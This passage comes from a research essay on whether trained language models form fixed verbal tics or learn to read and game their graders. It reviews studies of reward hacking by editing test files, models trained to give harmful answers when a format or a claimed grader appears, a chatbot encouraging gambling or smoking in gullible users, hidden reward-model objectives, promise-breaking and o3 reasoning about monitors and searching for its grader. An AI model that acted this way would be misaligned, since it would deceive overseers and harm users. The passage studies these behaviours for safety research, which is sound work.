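| The model learns that its grader now penalises the phrase | Continues | Continues | Stops | Stops |

If a quirk persists after a complaint, that is evidence only against the explanation that the model believes its grader rewards pleasing the user. The steering result is evidence against a completely fixed habit, at least for the three behaviours that Anthropic measured in coding tasks. Both results are compatible with a habit triggered by signs of grading, and also with a model that believes its grader checks for particular phrases. To tell these two explanations apart, an experiment has to change what the model believes its grader rewards.

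Evidence from ordinary use gives the habit explanation some further support. Anthropic examined transcripts of its staff using the model for coding and found that the model showed little awareness of graders. If the tics that users complain about also appear when that awareness is low, an active representation of the grader can't be sustaining them there. But the transcripts cover only coding at one company, and many complaints concern other kinds of conversation, where Anthropic didn't measure grader awareness. The tics in those conversations could have a different cause from the habits that steering weakened.

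## What do models learn when the quirk depends on the grader, the user or the task?

Developers often reward a behaviour in one context and not in others. For example, a chatbot may be rewarded for playfulness only when the user has chosen a playful personality. If the prompt shows which context applies, the model could learn a fixed habit, learn a habit limited to that context, or learn to work out what the grader wants. In the cases below, the outcome seems to have depended largely on what training did in the contexts where the behaviour wasn't rewarded.

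### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, ChatGPT users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

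The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced most of them to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. It added an instruction before the conversation telling the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor and to undercut pretension with humour. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others.

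The instruction asks for playful language, which explains some of this. OpenAI also compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were.

This reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present. Yet as mentions rose during training in answers with the instruction, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 78 of every 10,000 Nerdy answers and in one of every 10,000 others. If training doubles both rates, they become 156 and two. Nerdy answers still mention goblins far more often, but only because they did at the start. The reward seems to have added a fixed habit on top of an earlier difference between the two contexts.

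A blog post, *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), gives figures that point the other way. It reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality and fell by 3.2% under the default one. If these figures are right, the habit in GPT-5.4 depended almost entirely on the Nerdy personality. They are weak evidence, because the text of OpenAI's account doesn't include them. Both patterns could be real if OpenAI measured the rise during training in a different model. OpenAI doesn't name the model it used.

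OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. GPT-5.5 never had Nerdy, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison. OpenAI had by then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

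By GPT-5.5, the habit no longer needed the Nerdy instruction. Some dependence on context may have remained, since OpenAI joked that Codex is itself "quite nerdy". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which behaviour trained under one prompt returns under similar prompts. Grader reading is the least likely explanation, since a model that mentioned goblins because it had worked out that the Nerdy grader liked them would have had no reason to mention them more often elsewhere.

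### Why did the goblins spread?

OpenAI describes a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often in its training attempts. OpenAI then uses some of those attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. When the company searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. A wider search for tic words also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

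Another explanation is that nothing in training penalized goblins outside Nerdy. In the inequality that compares grader reading with a habit, d, the penalty from the other graders, would then be zero.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied how rewarding an answer to one prompt affects the answers to others when the same weights produce them all. They trained a small transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct product and one particular wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

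An accepted answer scores 1 and a rejected one 0. If the model's answers pass a fraction V of the time, an accepted answer has an advantage of 1 − V and a rejected one −V. Suppose that a share u of the problems accept a given wrong answer, and that the model gives this answer equally often on all of them. Through the shared weights, the problems together push the wrong answer up or down in proportion to

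u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

The wrong answer therefore gains from the other problems only if the share of them that accept it exceeds the model's pass rate. At the start of the experiment, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5% when each problem accepted a different wrong answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same one, the share after training averaged 16.0%, though one of the ten runs accounts for the rise above 12.8%. With a higher learning rate, all ten runs ended well above 12.8%. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared the wrong answer made almost no difference.

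Unlike giving a wrong product, mentioning a goblin doesn't make an answer fail. If graders outside Nerdy gave answers the same score with or without a goblin, those contexts contributed zero, rather than the −V that the multiplication problems would have contributed. Even a small amount of Nerdy training would then have made goblins more common in every context.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the penalty that would have prevented this. Training can act only on answers the model gives, so each context's influence depends on how often goblins appear there. If the training prompts had the same mix as ChatGPT's traffic, two thirds of the goblins would have appeared under Nerdy. A penalty on goblins in other contexts would then have needed to be about twice the Nerdy bonus to cancel its effect on the shared weights. This estimate leaves out that the model can learn to treat the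 contexts differently, which a penalty would also encourage.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly tested how mentions of goblins spread. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach two small language models to mention goblins under a certain system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation), then tested the models under other system prompts. In some runs they also tried to preserve each model's original behaviour when there was no system prompt, either by penalising changes to it or by mixing the model's original answers into the training data. The table shows the results for models trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

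| Model | Protection of the original behaviour | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Penalty for changes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Original answers mixed in | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Penalty for changes | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original answers mixed in | 64.7% | 5.4% |

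The goblins spread even though nobody fed the models' own goblin answers back into training. They mostly didn't spread when the models were also rewarded for behaving as before elsewhere, and this reward worked without targeting goblins specifically. Both results support the explanation that the goblins spread because nothing penalised them elsewhere.

Zhao and colleagues found that a habit learned through reinforcement learning also spread beyond its training prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that let the model write its own trivial tests, always under the same system prompt. Afterwards the model exploited the grader in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it. Penalising changes in how the model behaved when it had no system prompt kept the rate at or below 0.2% in every condition tested, including under the training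 prompt. The researchers suspect that the penalty stopped the model from trying the exploit often enough for reward to reinforce it.

How far the goblin habit spread depended on the system prompt used in training. The researchers compared each model's internal activity under 15 system prompts with its activity under none. Across 120 models, trained on goblin mentions and three other behaviours, a habit stayed more closely tied to its training prompt when that prompt produced more unusual activity (the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). When the training prompt was "Playful Mentor", which seems close to Nerdy, the goblin habit hardly spread. The rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than the average under others.

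If Nerdy resembled Playful Mentor in this respect, its reward alone should not have spread goblins as widely as OpenAI observed. Reused outputs could explain the wider spread. When Zhao and colleagues taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt and then trained it again under another prompt, the average gap between contexts was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the earlier training. The gap was bound to shrink because the model had already learned the habit everywhere, but the later training also strengthened the habit about equally in all contexts. At OpenAI, goblins in ordinary fine-tuning examples could have had the same effect as this earlier training, so that Nerdy's reward then affected all the model's answers.

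On balance, the missing penalty better explains the spread within a training run, because mentions without the Nerdy instruction rose while the reward was still in use. Reuse better explains how the habit reached GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the original reward may have affected it too. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that removes one cause and keeps the other, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

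### A behaviour that training penalises elsewhere

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on requests that a safe model should refuse. Each request appeared twice in the same training step, once in plain form and once rewritten in a special format. The grader rewarded full answers to the rewritten version and explicitly penalised full answers to the plain one.

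A full answer earned 1 in the special format and −1 in plain form, while a refusal earned close to zero. The fixed habits, always answering and always refusing, therefore averaged about zero on these requests, but answering only in the special format averaged about 0.5.

After 60 training steps, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests in the special format, up from 8%. The rate barely rose for plain requests. The researchers also tested three other formats that had not appeared in training. The rate rose somewhat for the one most like the training format and barely for the other two, so the model also responded to formats similar to the one it had trained on.

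This is a cue-bound habit, and the model's reasoning shows little sign of anything more. Before many of its harmful answers, the model gave no justification and seemed to treat the request as an ordinary technical problem. Khursheed and colleagues repeated the training with versions of the model that had first learned a written set of rules, including one against causing harm. By step 120, 92% of those versions' harmful answers followed an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% of the original model's. These arguments are excuses for breaking a rule rather than inferences about a grader. A model could still have been reading its grader without saying so in its reasoning, since its behavior would have been the same.

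The contrast with the goblins fits the idea that a penalty keeps a habit in its context, but gpt-oss-20b's earlier training may also have helped to contain the new behaviour. It had already learned to refuse harmful requests, whereas OpenAI's models had no particular reason to avoid goblins. Khursheed and colleagues didn't train a version without a penalty for answering plain requests.

### A message that announces a grader

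In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues replaced the special format with an opening message in which the user claims to be John, one of the people who grade the model during training. He says that he gives low scores to hedging and partial answers, and asks the model to keep the conversation secret. Before this training, the model never gave a harmful answer to the test requests, with or without the message. After 150 steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of them with the message and under 1% without it.

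Partway through the run, the model also gave harmful answers to as many as a third of the requests without the message, before the penalty confined the behaviour to requests with it. This is the most direct evidence here of what a penalty does, though it comes from a single run. The goblins also spread beyond the context that rewarded them, but if nothing penalised them there, there was no training pressure to reverse the spread.

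The model may have learned to respond to a trigger phrase, to respond to anyone who claims to be a grader, or to act on what the grader wants. The researchers tested the trained model with five altered messages, including two denials. The table shows how we would expect a model that had learned only one of these policies to respond, for each policy.

| Altered message | Habit tied to the wording | Habit tied to the idea of a grader | Reading the grader |
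|---|---|---|---|
| Same content without the original key words | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| The grader is called Maria | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| The grader is off duty and isn't scoring | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| The user denies being a grader, in much the same words | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |

The behaviour carried over to similar messages, including the paraphrase, more than to the denials. A model that had only memorised a phrase should have shown the opposite pattern, so this model must have learned something about the meaning. The wording could still have had some influence, since some of the behaviour remained after the denials.

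Only the off-duty message distinguishes between the last two columns, because it keeps the idea of a grader but removes the reason to please one. Khursheed and colleagues don't discuss its result separately, and their general finding about similar messages doesn't distinguish between the two columns.

The model's reasoning looks more like grader reading here than in any of the other cases. Before 94% of its harmful answers, it cited the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to comply, and before 22% it noted that the conversation might be a test. But the message had stated that preference, so the model didn't have to infer it. Training could also have strengthened remarks about the grader just because they accompanied rewarded answers. A better test would introduce a grader who prefers refusals. If the model then refused and cited that preference, the stated preference would be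 guiding its behaviour.

### Users whose feedback can be gamed

When developers train a chatbot on ratings from its users, each user is a grader, and the conversation may reveal what that user rewards. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated user ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge, such as to gamble or smoke. "Gameable" users rated the chatbot higher when it encouraged the urge, while the others preferred sound advice. Notes at the start of each conversation described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

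The model learned to encourage the gameable users and advise the others properly, even when only 2% of users were gameable (p = 0.02 in the algebra of habits and grader reading). If the bonus and the penalty are equal and reading doesn't reduce the reward, encouraging only the users it judges gameable gets more reward than never encouraging anyone only if the model identifies users correctly more than 98% of the time. The model could be that accurate because the researchers had written the notes to show which users were gameable.

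The training method probably helped as well. In each round, it used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. If the gameable users gave the highest ratings, their 2% of conversations could have supplied almost a third of the good examples. A method that used all conversations equally would have given those users much less influence.

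Williams and colleagues then varied the evidence about the users, half of whom were gameable. In one version the only sign was a favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use the notes about gullibility. Liking red doesn't by itself indicate how someone will rate a conversation, so the model must have learned this association from reward, resulting in a cue-bound habit. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" slowed learning by making the model more careful.

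In another version, conversations with both kinds of user began identically, so the model could tell the users apart only by their replies. The model encouraged harmful behaviour in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. This resembles how Weis and colleagues' agents identified an opponent from its moves, and it is the most plausible example of grader reading in this study. But a habit triggered by certain kinds of reply would produce the same figures. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could introduce users who reward something the model has never seen rewarded and check whether it adapts within the conversation.

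At these error rates, the model's gain also depends on the share of gameable users. With a bonus and penalty of 0.2, it would gain 0.055 per conversation if half the users were gameable, but lose 0.036 if only 2% were, because it would so often encourage people who penalise it. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the rates to change with the mix of users.

After training a model with 10% gameable users, the researchers asked it to reason in a private scratchpad, which they hadn't used in training. The model almost always justified its encouragement as good for the user rather than as a way to earn a high rating. This is some evidence against deliberate grader reading, although the model may have acted on expected ratings without writing about them.

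A habit that appears only with a rare cue is hard to detect. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model on tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), because the test prompts lacked the cue.

Paid raters are harder to target than users because a model usually has no information about the rater who will score its answer. Williams and colleagues therefore expect it to exploit raters' weaknesses only in ways that work on average. A fixed habit is enough for that. The researchers note an exception for raters who chat with the model themselves, since their messages can reveal what they like.

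### Biases learned from documents

In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a model for an auditing game, in which other researchers tried to discover its hidden objective. Unlike the other experiments, this one tested quirks that the model had never practised satisfying. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model learned 52 false beliefs about how reward models score responses, and further training taught it to hide them. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate. Another was that they give lower scores to Kotlin code with a certain feature.

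No single habit could satisfy all 52 biases, but a set of habits, each tied to its own cue, could. To test whether the model had learned such a set or something more general, Marks and colleagues trained it to exploit only some of the biases. It also exploited biases held back from this training. Habits learned by practice would not have covered those, so the result favours grader reading. The model seems to have learned to do whatever it believed reward models liked.

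But the model had learned about all the biases, including the held-back ones, from documents that the researchers wrote for that purpose, so it never had to discover an arbitrary preference from its scores. The documents might also have taught it to associate recipes with chocolate, in which case it could have added chocolate without reasoning about a reward model. Because the researchers deliberately trained the model to exploit biases, the experiment doesn't show that varied quirks would lead a model to do so without that training.

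*Diff Mining* compared the model's word predictions with those it made before this training. Words tied to individual biases, such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate", had become more likely, and so had "AI", which reflects the theme all the biases share. The model may therefore have stored a general idea about AI graders alongside the separate biases. But every document was about AI reward models, so "AI" could have become more likely even if the model had learned only the separate biases.

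## Does behaviour change when a model's beliefs about its grader change?

An experiment can distinguish a fixed habit from grader reading only if it changes what the model believes its grader rewards. Anthropic's steering experiment didn't change those beliefs. Marks and colleagues did plant such beliefs, but they also trained their model to exploit them.

Højmark and colleagues planted beliefs in models without training them to act on those beliefs. They mainly tested OpenAI's o3, using four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training). The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

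### Stating the grader's preference in the prompt

The easiest way to change what a model believes about its grader is to state the new belief in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues tried this with short Python exercises. They told the model that the grader preferred one coding style and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. In a second version, they swapped the two preferences. Both the early and the late o3 checkpoint shifted towards whichever style they were told the grader preferred.

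The size of the shift depended on where the statement appeared. When it was in the user's message, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed the late checkpoint's style by 69 percentage points and the early one's by 56. When it was in the system prompt or the developer's message, the early checkpoint shifted more. GPT-5.5, a later, safety-trained model, followed the grader's preferences over users' by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. Both figures became slightly negative when the researchers added one line labelling the exercise "subtle_bug".

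In one transcript, GPT-5.5's reasoning raised the possibility that the stated preference might be a trap to see if it would put its grade above OpenAI's wishes. Reasoning this clear was rare in the o3 checkpoints, where reasoning about the test was usually too long and tangled to explain the final choice. The late checkpoint was also worse at following ordinary instructions on a standard benchmark, which would weaken its response to any statement in a prompt.

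An irrelevant line can reverse this method's result, which is a better reason to distrust it than its failure to show the increase in reward-seeking the researchers expected. That failure is part of their case against the method, but relying on it alone would be circular.

Models also treat a claim in the prompt differently from something they know. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) gave an unmodified Qwen3-8B false facts in its prompt. On simple questions, only 9% of its answers acted on the false facts without mentioning the prompt. When the model went along with a false fact, it nearly always named the prompt as the source.

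### Planting a belief through documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model to predict text written as though a chosen claim were true. Højmark and colleagues started with a description of a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards a certain coding style. A language model extracted facts from the description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, training manuals and meeting transcripts. A model trained on these documents can draw on the belief when it writes code, without any mention of it in the prompt.

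The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI model complying. If they did, the model could imitate that behaviour, and a change in its style would not be evidence of how it treats graders.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) studied how deeply models hold such beliefs and found that this depends most on whether the documents agree with one another and state the claim clearly, and much less on whether they are realistic. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report that a belief can still fail to affect behaviour. Their models could answer direct questions about the documents but often didn't use the information when working on a task. The researchers therefore dropped two parts of the usual method that are meant to stop a model from bringing up the new fact everywhere: a tag before each document and a share of ordinary web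 text.

### The grader gap

Planting a single belief isn't enough to identify a model that reads its grader, because a model that learns that graders reward a style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer and saw it in early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law on coding style. The model concluded that the leadership wanted it to follow the law, and changed its style accordingly.

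The solution, contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning, sets two authorities against each other. One test uses two ways to build a list in Python. A list comprehension does this in one line, as in `[n for n in names if n[0] == "A"]`, while a for-loop starts with an empty list and adds the matching names one at a time.

The researchers train two copies of the same model. The first copy reads documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops. The second reads documents with the preferences reversed. Both then receive the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each writes comprehensions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, define the grader gap as

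grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy

The table shows the gap for four policies, with invented rates. The habit here is to write comprehensions 60% of the time.

| Policy | First copy (grader prefers comprehensions) | Second copy (grader prefers for-loops) | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure habit | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Pure grader reading | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
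| Always doing what users prefer | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Grader reading in 40% of answers, habit in the rest | 76% | 36% | +40 points |

In the last row, the habit adds 36 points to both rates, so the gap between them equals the share of answers in which the model reads its grader. A habit triggered by a cue in the prompt also produces no gap, because both copies see the same prompts.

The method is better at detecting grader reading than at ruling it out, because a gap of zero doesn't prove that a model relies on habit. A model that sided with the grader half the time and with users the other half would write comprehensions 50% of the time in both copies. A model that reads its grader but doesn't recall the documents while coding would also show a gap of zero. Højmark and colleagues accept that a null result on a new model could mean that the documents or the training recipe were poor.

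They report most averages in log-odds instead of percentage points, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, while the same nine-point rise from 50% to 59% multiplies them by only 1.4.

### Checking the measure on models with a known aim

Højmark and colleagues first tested the measure on models whose aims they had chosen, because nobody knows in advance how strongly o3 is inclined to please its grader. They trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leadership. Each version learned by imitating attempts that served the party it was meant to please when the three wanted different things.

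On short Python exercises, every version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version's average gap slightly favoured the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training it to please users moved the gap towards users on all four sets, but not always far enough to favour them.

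Comparing the gap at two checkpoints of a model is safer than interpreting one gap alone. The documents about one authority may be more convincing than those about another, which would bias any single gap. But the same documents can't by themselves explain why the gap grows between checkpoints. The check is also easier than the real task, because imitating a fairly small set of examples may produce a more superficial preference than long reinforcement learning does.

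### The gap during o3's training

The researchers trained 36 copies of each of the four o3 checkpoints, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. The style choices were comprehensions or for-loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or stopping at once. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which served as a control because the model had little reason to care about it.

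The researchers then measured style on 14 sets of coding tasks. In ten of these, the model writes code while facing a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report. The researchers scored only the style of the code, not how the model resolved the dilemma.

The grader gap, averaged over all 14 sets, trended upwards from the early to the late checkpoint, whichever authority opposed the grader. Gaps between the other authorities stayed roughly flat. If training had made o3 more responsive to authorities in general, some of those gaps should have grown too. The table gives the estimated probability that the grader gap grew between the two checkpoints.

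| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python exercises | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Promise-keeping | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Ethical dilemmas | 0.17 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Longer practice exercises | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The increase is well supported on average, but not on every kind of task. On the ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. Højmark and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that some tasks may elicit less reward-seeking or may not prompt the model to recall the documents.

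These probabilities account for random variation in the sampled answers but not in the fine-tuning, because the researchers trained only one copy per setting. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rate of comprehensions ranged from 82% to 86%. Any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so independent runs would probably vary more.

### Recall, suspicion and other explanations

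The late checkpoint also mentions the planted information more often in its chain of thought. On the ten dilemma tasks, it did so in about 11% of its longest stretches of reasoning, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. The gap could therefore have grown because the model recalled the documents more often, rather than because it became more inclined to follow the grader.

To check this, Højmark and colleagues kept only the answers in which the model correctly recalled an authority's preference. The average grader gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opposing authority. But this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten dilemma tasks, and only seven or eight of the 14 sets had enough data for the comparison.

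When the o3 checkpoints did mention the documents, they almost always mentioned the grader's preference and hardly ever anyone else's, so it is hard to tell whether o3 weighs the two authorities' preferences and follows the grader's, or considers only the grader's. The difference matters less for telling habit from grader reading, because a model that recalls its grader's preference while coding and acts on it is reading its grader in either case.

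What a model recalls may depend on whom it aims to please. After the contrastive training, the version of gpt-oss-120b that pleased OpenAI's leadership correctly recalled the EU law's preference in 27% of answers. When trained on the same EU documents without the opposing set, it recalled the preference every time.

Another explanation is that coding style is more closely related to graders than to executives, so a model might link coding style to graders more readily as it gets better at programming. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this directly by making the grader's preferences conflict with Python's official style guide, but they haven't run that experiment.

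The models might also have recognised the planted beliefs as false. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for signs of this and found one, in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring. The search could only detect doubts that a model put into words. In some answers, o3 treated the task as a test of priorities but still accepted the planted belief. A model that suspects such a test may side with the leadership because it expects the examiner to approve, and its grader gap would then understate how much it reads its graders.

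### Keeping a promise

A model that follows its grader's preference on quotation marks does little harm. Højmark and colleagues tested whether honesty also depends on the grader, using a coding task in which the model needs a restricted editing tool. To get access, the model must promise a supervisor never to use the tool, so it can finish the task only by breaking its promise.

One copy of each checkpoint read documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy read the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

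| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also grows in log-odds, from about 0.7 to 4.2, so the increase isn't an effect of the scale. A second test, in which the model is penalised unless it falsifies figures in a regulatory report, also showed a small gap early and a large one late. OpenAI has also reported written reasoning about reward from the same training run.

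The late checkpoint's 87% is close to its rate before it read any documents, so the belief that its grader rewards finished tasks didn't make it less honest. The opposite belief changed its behaviour, leading it to keep most of its promises. This may be because the late checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finished tasks, as they would have in much of its training.

At the early checkpoint, both copies broke their promises much less often than the model did before fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on thousands of documents about honesty makes a model more honest, whichever authority the documents attribute it to. The gap between the two rates is more informative here than either rate alone, because subtracting one from the other removes this effect, but only if it is equally strong in both copies. The 9% figure is not an estimate of how often o3 would break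 a promise in ordinary use.

Beliefs about honesty may also be harder to train into a model than beliefs about quotation marks, because they can conflict with what the model has already learned. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on coding tests as acceptable. The model then spoke well of such cheating, even when challenged. But when reinforcement learning later taught it to cheat, it became more broadly misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents could add new associations but did not easily override old ones.

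The early checkpoint's small gap could therefore mean that it cared less about its grader or that the new belief about honesty had less influence on it. All four checkpoints could recall the grader's coding preferences when asked, but *Shallow Beliefs* shows that a model can answer such questions correctly without holding the belief very deeply.

### Models that learned to cheat

A model can cheat without thinking about its grader. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests with `pytest.mark.skip`, which tells the testing software not to run them. This narrow rule can raise the model's score on many tasks, but it wouldn't make the model write loops differently if it came to believe that the grader preferred a different kind. If reward hacking consisted only of such rules, training a model to hack shouldn't change its grader gap.

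Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on coding tasks with unit tests. Both learned to pass the tests by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to the trained models and to the original versions. The table shows the grader gap for comprehensions on the short Python exercises, averaged over the three opposing authorities.

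| Model | Original | After training that led to reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents mentioned neither test files nor any other exploit, so the larger gaps suggest that both models had learned something broader than how to edit tests. Redwood's impression was that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly and that it reasoned more openly about reward, which matches the difference between the models. The comparison is less natural for Kimi K2.5, because the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership. On the promise-keeping task, Kimi's gaps were small or negative and very uncertain, partly because it almost never used one of the two error-handling styles.

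The fine-tuning also weakened the cheating somewhat, so the researchers were measuring a somewhat altered model. Afterwards, the gpt-oss-120b hacker edited test files no more often than the original model did, at 2% each. It still passed a deliberately impossible test in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the original, often by writing code that treated that test as a special case.

### Did varied graders cause the increase?

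The o3 results show that grader reading grew during training, but not that variation between graders caused the growth, because no run changed how diverse the graders were. The late checkpoint had trained longer than the early one and was more capable, and either difference could make a model more sensitive to its grader. OpenAI's training tasks may well have included graders that reward different things, but the study doesn't describe them. The study also covers only one training run of one model.

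The Redwood models fit poorly with the claim that constant quirks produce habits. Their tests seem to have had the same weakness throughout, because the models could edit the test files, so a habit of editing them should have been enough. Yet both models became more sensitive to beliefs about graders. This fits the earlier argument that even a constant quirk can encourage grader reading if satisfying it takes different work on each task, such as editing a different test file. The two models ended up with very different gaps, so starting tendencies probably matter too. Redwood hadn't published the details of the training when the study appeared, so the graders may have varied more than this description suggests.

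A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps. The first copy would have a single grader. The second would have several graders, each penalising what others reward, and its prompts would include cues showing which one is scoring. If variation between graders matters, the second copy should finish with the larger grader gap.

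## Why do the same models show fixed tics in conversation and reason about graders in coding tasks?

Until someone runs that comparison, the best evidence about frontier models is what their developers have seen during training. Models with stubborn verbal tics also speculate about who will grade their code and how. The tics mostly appear in conversation and the speculation in coding tasks, so differences between the two settings may explain why the same models do both.

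### Metagaming during o3's training

In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of metagaming, or reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task as presented. The word comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model can metagame without suspecting that it is being tested. For example, it is metagaming if it follows an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation, whether or not the monitor exists.

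The researchers followed part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. At the start, 2% of o3's answers to alignment tests mentioned that it might be in such a test. By the end, 20.6% did, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. On hard engineering tasks the figure stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense increased there too. On an impossible coding task, for example, o3 reasoned about whether hidden tests would detect its workaround. It also began to search its surroundings for a presumed grader.

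In a test where o3 could falsify readings that exceeded a limit, metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth. o3 also didn't become much better at telling tests from real use when the researchers asked it to. They suggest that training had made it more inclined to think about tests.

Incentives also mattered in another test, in which OpenAI told o3 that it was answering questions in an evaluation. In one version, a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and in the other, a score below the threshold would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the first version, where doing well had an unwelcome consequence, even though o3 was told in both that it was being evaluated. Perhaps it reasoned more about the evaluation when it was less obvious which answer would count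 as a success.

Less formal observations are consistent with this. Researchers who worked on the study saw almost no reasoning about oversight when the model solved very simple Python problems or answered single questions about AI research. They also saw almost none in about 100 tasks where the user explicitly permitted an action that might otherwise look alarming. The one exception was a request for a convincing phishing email for a training course, where the right response was unclear.

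Metagaming is much rarer in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. The two figures aren't comparable, since they come from different models and count different things. Both include only reasoning that a model wrote out, a monitor flagged and a person confirmed, so they probably miss some cases. But o3 metagamed in more than half of its answers to some alignment tests, and stricter counting is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

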